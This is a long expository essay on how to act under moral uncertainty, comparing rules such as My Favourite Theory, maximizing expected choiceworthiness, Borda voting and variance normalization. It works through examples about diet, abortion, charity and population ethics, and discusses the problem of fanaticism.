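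Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version of the rule in 2014. MacAskill and colleagues report that they made two repairs before turning to the counting problem. First, if two theories tie for first place, a person should not follow the one she has violated more recently. Otherwise someone evenly split over abortion could sabotage a clinic one day and punish himself for it the next. Second, if her favourite theory permits several options, she should consult her second favourite, and so on. This gives the right answer for Jane, who would enjoy the risotto as much as the foie gras and thinks animals might matter morally: she should choose the risotto.

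Gustafsson and Torpman answer the counting problem by treating two theories as versions of the same theory if a person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. The test is clear, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues describe Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she divides the 0.98 equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ only in rare cases. All 98 favour equal shares here, but each has a credence of only 0.01. Utilitarianism is therefore still her single favourite theory, so under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule she should choose the unequal distribution.

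Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories whose stakes can be compared, and following the group with the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues answer that Tracy's problem returns if none of her theories can be compared. But that is a strong assumption about 98 versions of prioritarianism that differ only slightly. If they can be compared with one another, they form a group with a credence of at least 0.98, and Tracy chooses equal shares. The suggestion therefore partly meets the objection, although it does so by using expected choiceworthiness within each group.

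My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem because splitting a theory into ten does not change the total credence behind an option. But MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, show that it can lead a person to make cyclical choices. In their example, Ursula has almost equal credence in three theories, which value four options as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 (33%) | Theory 2 (33%) | Theory 3 (34%) |
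|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A-minus | 3 | 1 | 2 |

She starts with A. When offered B, she switches because it is better on two of the three theories. For the same reason, she then switches from B to C and from C to A-minus, even though A-minus is worse than A on every theory. Philosophers call this a money pump, since someone could charge her for each exchange and leave her with less than she began with. If she averaged the numbers, A would score 3.00, B 2.68, C 2.32 and A-minus 2.00, and she would never give up A.

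Both simple rules also fail to account for how much is at stake. If a person has a credence of 0.51 that one option is slightly better and 0.49 that it is a grave wrong, she should choose that option under either rule. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine for a woman and a chimpanzee, could not split the drug under either rule, because splitting it is certain to be slightly wrong.

### The average and the argument for it

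Written out, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the sum of a person's credence in each theory times A's choiceworthiness on that theory:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) illustrates the formula with a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. She has a credence of 0.4 that she should simply do the most good, in which case giving to the Malaria Consortium is worth 1,000 and giving to her relatives is worth 10. She has a credence of 0.6 that she owes more to her family, in which case giving to the charity is worth 40 and giving to her relatives is worth 60. The charity's score is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and her relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. She should therefore give to the charity, even though she thinks her relatives are probably the better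 choice.

The main argument for the formula is an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain, which also multiplies values by probabilities and adds them up. People use it whether they are unsure about the weather, an election or a share price, and MacAskill and Ord see no reason why uncertainty about morality should need a different method. Probabilities can guide choices even about truths that could not have been otherwise, which moral truths, if there are any, would be. Mathematical truths are also of this kind, and someone who has to bet on whether a large number is prime still goes by the odds.

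Their best case is about Sophie, who is sure that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of time and money finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd. Critics such as Weatherson and Harman could still insist on the difference, but they would have to explain why so much should depend on something Sophie can't detect.

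The analogy is a stronger argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike than for using this particular formula. Some decision theorists think a rational person may give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. MacAskill and Ord are open to that view, and say that if it is right about factual risks, people should treat moral risks the same way.

Another objection is that the formula demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people should have some credence in this conclusion, and few think that giving is wrong, so the formula might seem to require anyone who thinks Singer has even a slight chance of being right to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person who rejects Singer's argument usually has a reason not to give, because the money would do her own family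 and friends some good.

They estimate the stakes from a cost of about $3,200 to save a child's life. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to pay that much for a one in ten chance of saving a child drowning nearby, but would be less sure if the chance were one in a hundred. This suggests that the stakes if Singer is right are between ten and a hundred times the stakes if he is wrong. A person with a credence of 0.1 in his conclusion should then give, while someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money. They call the argument very rough, but it does show that a small credence in Singer's conclusion is not always enough to require giving.

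### Comparing the stakes on different theories

The lottery winner could add up her numbers only because Makins wrote both theories' numbers on the same scale. Moral theories don't come with a shared unit. A theory's numbers express how large one difference in value is compared with another on the same theory. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the theory unchanged but give it ten times as much influence on the average. The formula therefore gives no answer without an intertheoretic comparison, which is a judgement about how much is at stake on one theory relative to another.

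Sometimes the comparison seems obvious, as it did for Susan, whose two theories differed only about the chimpanzee. Other pairs are much harder to compare. Utilitarians and prioritarians, for example, agree that saving two people who are exactly alike is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one such person might seem to provide a shared unit.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this method fails because different cases can give incompatible exchange rates between the same two theories. Suppose the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years, while the utilitarian value is the length itself. If a sixteen-year-old gains nine more years, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1 and the utilitarian gain is 9, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If a sixty-four-year-old gains nine more years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about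 0.54, and the utilitarian gain is still 9, so one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen utilitarian ones.

Some philosophers conclude that the value rival moral theories assign to options cannot be compared. Others would put the theories on a common scale using a mathematical feature of each, such as the distance in value between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues reject this as an account of how theories actually compare. It would imply, for example, that a person who came to believe that animals matter must also think human lives matter less than before, because the same range of value would now have to cover more creatures.

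MacAskill and colleagues also argue that two theories can agree on every ranking and every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie used to think her family's welfare mattered more than a stranger's, and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She may have decided that family ties add nothing, so her relatives matter less than she had thought, or that she should treat everyone as a brother or sister, so strangers matter more. Her choices between people would be the same either way, but disappointment would be a fitting response to the first discovery and a new sense of connection to the second. MacAskill and colleagues call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other. Anyone who thinks that a theory consists only of its rankings will deny that there is a difference, and Sophie's feelings are not decisive evidence against that view. If there is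 a difference, it matters a great deal for choices like what to eat.

### Chicken or vegetables

Harry is deciding between chicken and a vegetarian meal. He has most credence in what MacAskill and colleagues call ordinary morality. In their deliberately crude version, a unit of human welfare counts for 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare for 1. Harry would gain 0.01 units of welfare from the chicken and 0.001 from the vegetarian meal, but eating the chicken reduces animal welfare by one unit. On ordinary morality, the chicken therefore scores 99 (0.01 × 10,000 − 1) and the vegetarian meal scores 10 (0.001 × 10,000).

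Harry also has some credence in the view that human and animal welfare count equally. A unit of either counts for 10,000 if equality raises the value of animal welfare to that of humans, or for 1 if it lowers the value of human welfare to that of animals.

| Meal | Ordinary morality | Equality raises animals | Equality lowers humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

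Let p be his credence in equality, with the rest in ordinary morality. If equality raises the value of animals, the chicken's expected choiceworthiness is 99(1 − p) − 9,900p, or 99 − 9,999p, and the vegetarian meal's is 10. The vegetarian meal therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness when p is greater than 89 ÷ 9,999, or about 0.9 per cent.

If equality lowers the value given to humans, the chicken scores 99(1 − p) − 0.99p, or 99 − 99.99p. The vegetarian meal scores 10(1 − p) + 0.001p, or 10 − 9.999p. The vegetarian meal now scores higher only when p is above 89 ÷ 89.991, or about 98.9 per cent.

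The numbers in the third column are exactly 10,000 times those in the fourth, so someone certain of equality would eat the same meal on either version, and the difference matters only to someone in doubt. MacAskill and colleagues think that a person may reasonably have credence in both versions, and that ordinary moral argument should largely settle how much to have in each.

Suppose that Harry divides his credence between the two versions of equality, with 0.01 in each and 0.98 in ordinary morality. The chicken then scores about −2 and the vegetarian meal about 10. Nearly all of the difference comes from the higher-stakes version, so he needs only a little credence in that version to favor the vegetarian meal, and the result is not halfway between the two thresholds. This is a mild form of fanaticism, the problem that a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes can determine the choice.

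### What doubt can and cannot settle

Several philosophers hoped that moral doubt would settle moral questions without deciding who was right. On their reasoning, if eating meat may be gravely wrong and eating vegetables is certainly harmless, even someone confident that eating meat is acceptable should choose the vegetables. Lockhart applied similar reasoning to abortion and concluded that much of the philosophical debate about it was unnecessary for practical purposes.

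This does not follow, partly because the answer can depend on how Harry compares the two theories, as the chicken calculation shows. MacAskill and colleagues add that the safe option often carries moral risks of its own. People who buy beef cause farmers to raise more cattle, and some of those cattle may have good lives. If it is good to create happy animals, as total utilitarians think, it may be wrong not to buy the beef. And if a strict diet costs $1.53 a week more than eating whatever is cheapest, the extra comes to about $3,200 over forty years, which they estimate is enough to save a life in a poor country.

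In one example about abortion, Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks the fetus probably has no right to life. Continuing the pregnancy and giving the child up for adoption would be a large personal sacrifice, but abortion might be gravely wrong. The usual argument is that she should therefore continue the pregnancy. But on some views it is wrong to bring another person into an overpopulated world, and on others she should use her time and money to save people who already exist.

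How much these other duties matter again depends on how the moral views are compared. Suppose that on ordinary morality killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and that Isobel has some credence in the view that they are equally bad. This second view could mean that letting someone die is as bad as killing is on ordinary morality, in which case the lives she could save with the same resources become the largest moral consideration in her decision. It could instead mean that killing is only as bad as letting someone die is on ordinary morality, in which case her credence in the view hardly affects the result.

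MacAskill and colleagues think the argument from doubt is basically right about eating factory-farmed chicken and other animals with similarly bad lives, although even there it depends on the judgement that such lives are not worth living. They conclude that people still have to judge how plausible each view is and how the stakes compare, not that abortion or eating meat is permissible.

Doubt has clearer effects when the plausible alternatives to one's view all lean the same way. Some people think that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness, and others think the two matter equally, but hardly anyone thinks that suffering matters less. A utilitarian who doubts her view somewhat should therefore give relieving suffering a little extra weight. The same reasoning supports giving extra weight to the badly off and to one's own family and friends, though the latter is less comfortable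 for effective altruists. This reasoning shows which way to adjust, but the size of the adjustment depends on one's credences and on how the theories compare.

### Theories that only rank the options

Some moral theories rank acts but give no numbers to average. MacAskill and colleagues read Kant as holding that murder is worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, without saying how much worse. For a person whose theories are all of this kind, they use voting methods, giving each theory a vote weighted by that person's credence in it.

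They recommend the Borda rule. In its simplest form, an option gets one point under each theory for every option that theory ranks below it. A person using the rule multiplies each theory's points by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Their example is Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. A retrial would postpone the acquittal and make a riot much less likely.

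| Verdict | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontology (31%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| Innocent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

The retrial's total is 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134, so Julia should order one. Under either of the simple rules she would convict an innocent man, because a guilty verdict has the largest single share of her credence, even though theories that make up 65 per cent of her credence rank it last.

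Specialists in voting often prefer Condorcet methods, in which an option wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because they can respond perversely when a person's credences change. In one of their cases, a commander with four options and five moral theories hears a good argument for the fifth theory and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The winning option then changes to one that is worse according to that theory. This can't happen under the Borda rule.

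Under the Borda rule, dividing an option into two nearly identical ones, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, can change which option wins. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size and splitting that size between the new options when it is divided. This works in their examples, where they stipulate the sizes, but in real decisions somebody would have to choose them.

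The result can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Jason is hiring one of three applicants. He has a credence of 0.3 in the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 in B, C, A and 0.4 in C, A, B. The totals are 100 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so he should hire C. If A then withdraws, B is better than C on theories that make up 60 per cent of his credence, so he should hire B instead. He could avoid this by ranking every conceivable option, not just those he has, but no one could carry out that calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept the inconsistency.

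Accepting the Borda rule weakens one argument against My Favourite Option, that it can lead to circular choices. When there are only two options, both rules always favour the one that is more likely to be better. If Ursula's theories only ranked her options, the Borda rule would therefore lead her to the same circular choices. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues call money-pump arguments "of dubious cogency" and refer readers to work on why people with circular preferences need not fall for money pumps. If that is a good defence of the Borda rule, it is also a good defence of My Favourite Option against the charge that MacAskill and Ord made two years earlier. It does not answer the objection that My Favourite Option ignores everything below first place, as in Julia's case.

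### Giving each theory an equal say

Other theories have a scale but share no unit with their rivals. Suppose a person is evenly split between two such theories. Options A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If she averaged these figures, C would beat B by 50 to 49.5, but only because the second theory's values happen to be written in larger numbers. The Borda rule would give a three-way tie, ignoring that B is nearly the best option on both theories.

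For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance normalization, which they call variance voting. It rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same spread. For each theory, the person subtracts the average value from each option's value and divides the result by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). In this example, the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45.

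| Option | First theory | Second theory | First, rescaled | Second, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

Option B now wins clearly, and multiplying either theory's original numbers by ten would make no difference.

Lockhart's earlier, simpler method treats the best options on all theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad. It also favours B here, but it gives too much influence to theories that rate every option as either best or worst. Suppose that on one theory lying is absolutely wrong, and that on another the worst possible act is to force ten billion people to live in agony. Under a version of Lockhart's method that covers every possible choice, lying on the first theory is as bad as causing that agony on the second. A person with a credence of one in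 a hundred million in the absolute ban would then have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family. Equalizing the variance reduces the ban's influence, because a theory that uses only the two extreme values has a high variance for its range.

Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that there are many other ways of treating theories equally. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness cannot show how theories really compare. They use equal influence only to make decisions in cases where there is no comparison to discover. They also give a mathematical reason for choosing the variance. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that.

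This has an awkward result when people rescale their theories separately for each decision, as MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend. Given equal credence, a theory on which the choice of dinner is trivial then has as much influence over that choice as one on which it is a matter of life and death. They reply that if two theories really cannot be compared, there is no fact about which has more at stake. So if Kira's theories share a scale, the human-only view should have little influence over her choice, but if they do not, its influence should be in proportion to her 40 per cent credence.

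Most people have some credence in theories of all these kinds. Combining the comparable theories first and bringing in the others afterwards can go wrong, because losing confidence in a theory that favours an option can make that option win, when it should not help it. Suppose someone has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks A above B above C, 2/9 in a theory on which these options are worth 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one on which they are worth 0, 10 and 20. If she combines the last two first, C comes out ahead, with a joint credence of 5/9 that outweighs the remaining theory. If she then gives up the 2/9 theory, on which A is best, A wins instead.

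MacAskill and colleagues therefore rescale all the theories in a single step, using Borda scores for those that only rank options. Christian Tarsney has pointed out that the same problem can recur when the facts are also uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person should average over moral theories and factual possibilities together. The drawback is that this ignores any theory's own rule for handling risk, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

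### Should the formula be extended or changed?

In *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, a review of the book, Rosenqvist (2024) asks whether the account needs to be so complex. The belief that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context, is by itself too vague to act on. The sensible response is to make it more precise or set it aside, rather than design a new decision rule for it. Rosenqvist wonders why theories that only rank options should not also be revised to fit the formula, which would keep the account simpler and easier to use.

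The comparison seems unfair to such theories. Julia gets no help from the vague belief, but she can learn from a complete ranking which verdict is best, worst and in between. If a Kantian denies that there is any fact about how much worse murder is than lying, her theory is not unfinished, and adding numbers would change it into one that she may not find plausible.

Makins accepts much of what MacAskill and colleagues say but thinks they put the wrong numbers into the formula. Makins calls their approach the "Analogical View", because it treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and lists three problems with it. First, many moral codes don't assign numbers to acts; the Ten Commandments do not even rank the acts they forbid. Second, theories that do assign numbers may have no common unit. Third, a theory with large enough numbers can outweigh all the others, however unlikely it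 is.

Makins traces all three to the same cause. In ordinary decision theory the values come from what the person wants, but here they come from the moral theories. Makins would have the lottery winner ask how much she would want to give to the charity if the impartial theory were true, instead of how much value that theory assigns to the gift. Her answer would reflect her moral commitment and her other concerns, including her own interests. Since all the numbers would then measure one person's desires, they would share a scale. She could supply a number for the Ten Commandments too. An unlikely theory could dominate her decision only if she cared enormously about what was at stake if it were true.

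Makins's proposal removes the need for a unit that belongs to the theories themselves, but it also changes the question. MacAskill and colleagues ask what a rational and morally conscientious person with given credences would choose. On Makins's proposal, two people with the same credences can rationally choose differently because one cares less about morality. A lottery winner who would hardly mind neglecting distant strangers, even if the impartial theory were true, could rationally keep the money in the family. That may be the right account of what is rational for her, but it gives less help to someone who already wants to do what is right and is trying to work out how much each theory should count.

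## Can an unlikely theory with enormous stakes decide everything?

Harry's choice between chicken and vegetables was a mild case of fanaticism. When a person maximizes expected choiceworthiness, a theory she considers far less likely than its rivals can decide her choice if its stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates this with a case called "Lives or Souls". A donor is nearly certain that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where her money will save one child's life. She could instead give to the Against Hell Foundation, which reliably converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion, but she accepts that, if it is true, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life.

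Suppose that her credence in the religion is one in a thousand, and that on its teaching a soul is worth a million lives.

| Donation | Religion false (99.9%) | Religion true (0.1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hell charity | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The hell charity comes out a thousand times better, although she is 99.9 per cent sure that it achieves nothing. It would still rank higher at any credence above one in a million. If her credence were lower, a religion with a sufficiently worse hell would produce the same result.

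### Large populations

The same thing can happen with theories that many philosophers take seriously. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider someone who is unsure how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and the average view ranks them by average wellbeing.

Suppose the average wellbeing in a population is 50, and one more person could be added with a wellbeing of 10. On the total view, this is an improvement of 10, however many people there already are. On the average view, it makes things worse, but by less and less as the population grows. If a unit on the total view counts the same as a unit on the average view, adding the person has a higher expected value than not adding them whenever the credence in the total view is above the figure in the last column.

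| People already there | Change on the total view | Change on the average view | Credence needed in the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +10 | −4 | 29% |
| 99 | +10 | −0.4 | 4% |
| 999,999 | +10 | −0.00004 | 0.0004% |

A different exchange rate between the two views would change these figures but not the trend. Greaves and Ord show that for any nonzero credence in the total view, there is a population size beyond which adding the person has the higher expected choiceworthiness. They get the same result for reducing the risk of extinction and for settling other planets. In those cases, as the possible future population grows, the stakes grow without limit on the total view but not on the rival views.

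Some philosophers have designed compromise theories that resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large. Someone who divides her credence between the two views ends up acting more like a supporter of the average view when the population is small and of the total view when it is large.

The result depends on several assumptions. It concerns only how good outcomes are, not rights or duties. Each theory must assign numerical values to outcomes, rank every pair of outcomes without cycles, and give an outcome the same value whether or not it actually happens. The stakes must also be comparable across theories, at an exchange rate that does not change as the population grows. Greaves and Ord call their restrictions serious and say they adopted them because they have little idea how to handle the general case.

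Even among theories that meet these conditions, the total view does not always prevail. On a critical-level view, adding a person is good only if her wellbeing is above some fixed level. Having 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with a critical level of 10 has the same effect as having 50 per cent credence in a view with a critical level of 2. If future lives were mediocre, or the critical level high, the combined view would count against a large population just as strongly. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views are also unbounded. These views may count future suffering fully but future happiness only a little, so a vast future could be enormously bad. An asymmetric view could therefore oppose preventing extinction more and more strongly as the future grew, which Greaves and Ord doubted any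 serious theory would do.

To see whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if it gave up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime wellbeing. Since 70 trillion future lives are at stake, on the total view the sacrifice saves 700 million lives in expectation, while the wellbeing given up is equivalent to 7 million lives. On a person-affecting view, only the lost wellbeing counts. The total view therefore supports the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, and prevails if the decision-maker has about a hundredth as much credence in it as in the person-affecting view. For the choice to settle 100,000 planets, the required credence falls to about one in 100 million.

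These estimates assume that both views place the same value on a benefit to someone already alive. They are also rough, but even if the one for space settlement were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the required credence would still be tiny. The average view may not even need to be outweighed. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that the average view behaves like a critical-level view when there are enough people or other creatures whom our choices cannot affect. Its stakes, whether for or against adding people, then also rise with the number added.

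### George's car

Moral doubt can also seem to demand too much even without astronomical numbers. In "Nets or Wheels", another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks for the money, which would save a child's life. He is confident in common-sense morality, on which giving is admirable but not required, but he cannot quite dismiss Singer's view that it is required. Since giving is permissible on both views, it seems he must give up the car, however small his credence in Singer's view.

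That argument fails if George has a reason of his own to buy the car, because he may then keep the money as long as his credence in Singer's view is low enough. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that rejecting the formula for handling doubt as too demanding counts the same consideration twice. If a theory is less plausible because it is so demanding, George should already have lowered his credence in it, and he cannot use the same point again to reject the formula.

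The charge of double counting seems only partly fair. George may have lowered his credence for that reason and still find that his remaining credence is enough to require giving up the car. He objects that a view he largely rejects can override one he largely accepts. The next few thousand dollars he saves could protect another child, so the argument will apply again. It weakens only as he gets poorer and each gift becomes a greater sacrifice.

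### Is this only the old problem of tiny probabilities?

MacAskill and colleagues reply to the charge of fanaticism mainly by arguing that the same problem arises when only the facts are in doubt. In "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. However little you believe him, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Nobody has a wholly satisfactory answer, but MacAskill and colleagues expect that the best answer for factual doubt will also work for moral doubt. "Lives or Souls" gives them some support, since whether there is a hell is at least partly a question of fact.

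This is a good reason not to blame the problem on treating moral and factual doubt alike, but it doesn't make the donor's choice any more sensible. Baker (2024) also argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the remedies decision theorists have proposed for factual doubt do not transfer easily to morality.

One remedy is to put an upper limit on value. A person may be able to do this with her own preferences, but not with a moral theory. Under total utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. A version with a limit is a different theory, and if she keeps any credence in the original, its stakes can still dominate her decision.

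She could instead leave the theories as they are and limit how much their numbers affect her choice. In Baker's example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which assigns two options values of 10 and 5, and 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, which assigns them values of 5 and 1,000,000. The second option has the higher expected value, by about 15 to 10. Baker then converts each number x into 100 × tanh(x/100), a curve that flattens as it approaches 100. The million becomes 100, and the first option has the higher expected value on the converted numbers, by about 10 to 5.

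Baker considers this response plausible, but it also reduces stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 to about 100 each. Someone with a credence of 0.49 in a theory with the larger stakes and 0.51 in a rival with the smaller ones would therefore follow the rival, even though ten times as much is at stake on the first theory. A person who takes doubt seriously should also be unsure whether to limit the numbers at all. If she weighs the limited rule against the unlimited one, much more is at stake on the unlimited rule, so the same problem arises in choosing between the rules. She could avoid this by holding that the correct rule of choice applies whether or not she believes in it. MacAskill and colleagues already accept that some standard must apply in this way, so they may have little difficulty accepting this reply.

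Other decision theorists would ignore very small probabilities. But then a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny and has a tiny chance of causing doom would be treated as if it just paid a penny. Others would ignore only possibilities that a person knows to be false. That may deal with the mugger, but Baker thinks nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For example, ordinary moral arguments cannot rule out an amplified version of a theory, because it gives the same verdicts and explanations as the original. Having less credence in more extreme versions does not always solve the problem. If a person's credence halves each time the stakes triple, each version adds more to the expected value than the one before.

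Normalization prevents fanaticism but hides real differences in what is at stake. Baker imagines someone evenly divided between Singer's view and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that is inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. Surely she should devote more effort to helping the poor than to bowling, yet after normalization the two views have equal influence over her choice. MacAskill and colleagues reserve normalization for theories that cannot be compared, so it doesn't help in "Lives or Souls", where the donor accepts the comparison.

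### Absolute prohibitions

Some theories seem to involve infinite stakes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a credence of 99 per cent in utilitarianism, on which he should lie, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify a lie. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, then lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and he must let the ten people die.

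Jacob Ross suggested either accepting such results or giving no more than infinitesimal credence to theories that lead to them. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. Doug can imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all his intellectual peers coming to believe it after long reflection, so he should not rule it out completely. Accepting the result would not tell him what to do either, because he should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the ten. With infinities on both sides, the expected choiceworthiness of his options is undefined.

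They suggest that an absolutist theory may rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Doug could then use the Borda rule, and no infinite value would enter the calculation. This suits absolutists who deny that wrongs have sizes, but not those who think lying is infinitely worse.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that utilitarians and absolutists might agree about how wrong a lie is. Saving ten lives would then be hugely important on utilitarianism, but only a tie-breaker on absolutism. It is more natural to assume that the two sides agree about the value of a life and disagree about the lie. Doug can have some credence in each version of utilitarianism. On the book's figures, he should lie if his credence in the version that agrees with absolutism about the lie is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

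This gives the intuitive answer, but for an odd reason. The first version of utilitarianism, which MacAskill and colleagues find more natural, has no effect on the part of the calculation that decides the matter. Even if Doug had 98 per cent of his credence in it, his choice would depend entirely on the two theories that share the other 2 per cent. Neither suggestion helps with "Lives or Souls" or the extinction case, where large finite numbers are enough to cause the problem.

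### Rules that resist fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem formally and looks for rules that avoid it. Its example is a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms and has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a strict deontology. The left room scores −1 under utilitarianism and −10,000 under deontology, and the right room scores −2 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though utilitarianism, which has 99 per cent of its credence, favours the left.

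Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever the original theories and options, one can always add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking by themselves, even if the original theories would rank the options differently. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero, and they call this most extreme form "Pascalian".

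One alternative is a trimmed average. For each option, the robot discards the theories with the highest and lowest scores, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, it drops the deontology and enters the left room. This rule stops theories with a combined credence of k or less from dominating the average, but not those with more. The threshold is also abrupt, since a theory with extreme scores has no influence at a credence of 0.10 and full influence at 0.11. Somebody has to choose k.

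The other alternative is to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. Under this rule, theories that together hold less than half of the credence cannot override the rest, but a single theory with more than half always decides the outcome. Suppose that Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, becomes 51 per cent sure that a chimpanzee's welfare has no value. She would then give the whole vial to Anne, although splitting it would leave Anne almost as well off and might prevent a grave wrong. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that less fanatical rules are also less sensitive to stakes, and favour a compromise with moderate trimming.

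### Accepting the conclusion

Anyone who keeps the formula could accept its implications. Baker thinks they would have to make studying high-stakes theories a top priority. Since some infinities are larger than others, this would lead them beyond philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. They would also have to live by whichever theory prevailed, or else constantly act against their own judgement. Baker counts this in favour of rival approaches that avoid the problem, such as My Favourite Theory or a moral parliament.

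Greaves and Ord accept part of the conclusion. People sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of a claim is well below 1 per cent, but a minute credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not govern anyone's life. They think their extinction case is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1 per cent in the total view or a similar view, and because most people already think extinction would be very bad. Their figures support this, since the credence needed in that case is also about 1 per cent.

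Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with the "Repugnant Conclusion", Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of very well-off people. The formula leads to a very similar conclusion given even a tiny credence in the total view. They think this may justify changing the rule for extreme cases, and they do not consider it unreasonable to reject the rule altogether.

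### The train to crazy town

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described effective altruist reasoning as a "train to crazy town". The early stops include helping poor people abroad and improving the lives of farmed animals, and the later ones include shrimp, the far future and digital minds. People who focus on the far future stay on longer than colleagues who focus on the present. The blogger Scott Alexander had similarly worried in 2015 that either animals do not matter at all or they are so numerous that they outweigh every other concern. He chose to stop following the argument to preserve his sanity.

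Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to the movement's causes, went much further. Before his conviction for fraud, he said that he would accept a 49 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 51 per cent chance of doubling its value. Taking that gamble ten times would raise the expected value by about 22 per cent, but the world would have only a roughly 0.1 per cent chance of surviving.

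One reason to stop following an argument before it reaches an extreme conclusion is that people make mistakes in long, abstract reasoning, and a conclusion may seem crazy because the calculation left something out. But common sense has also led people astray, including into accepting slavery, so a person who distrusts the argument for shrimp should also distrust her confidence that shrimp do not matter. Human fallibility is a reason to give such arguments limited weight, but not to ignore them.

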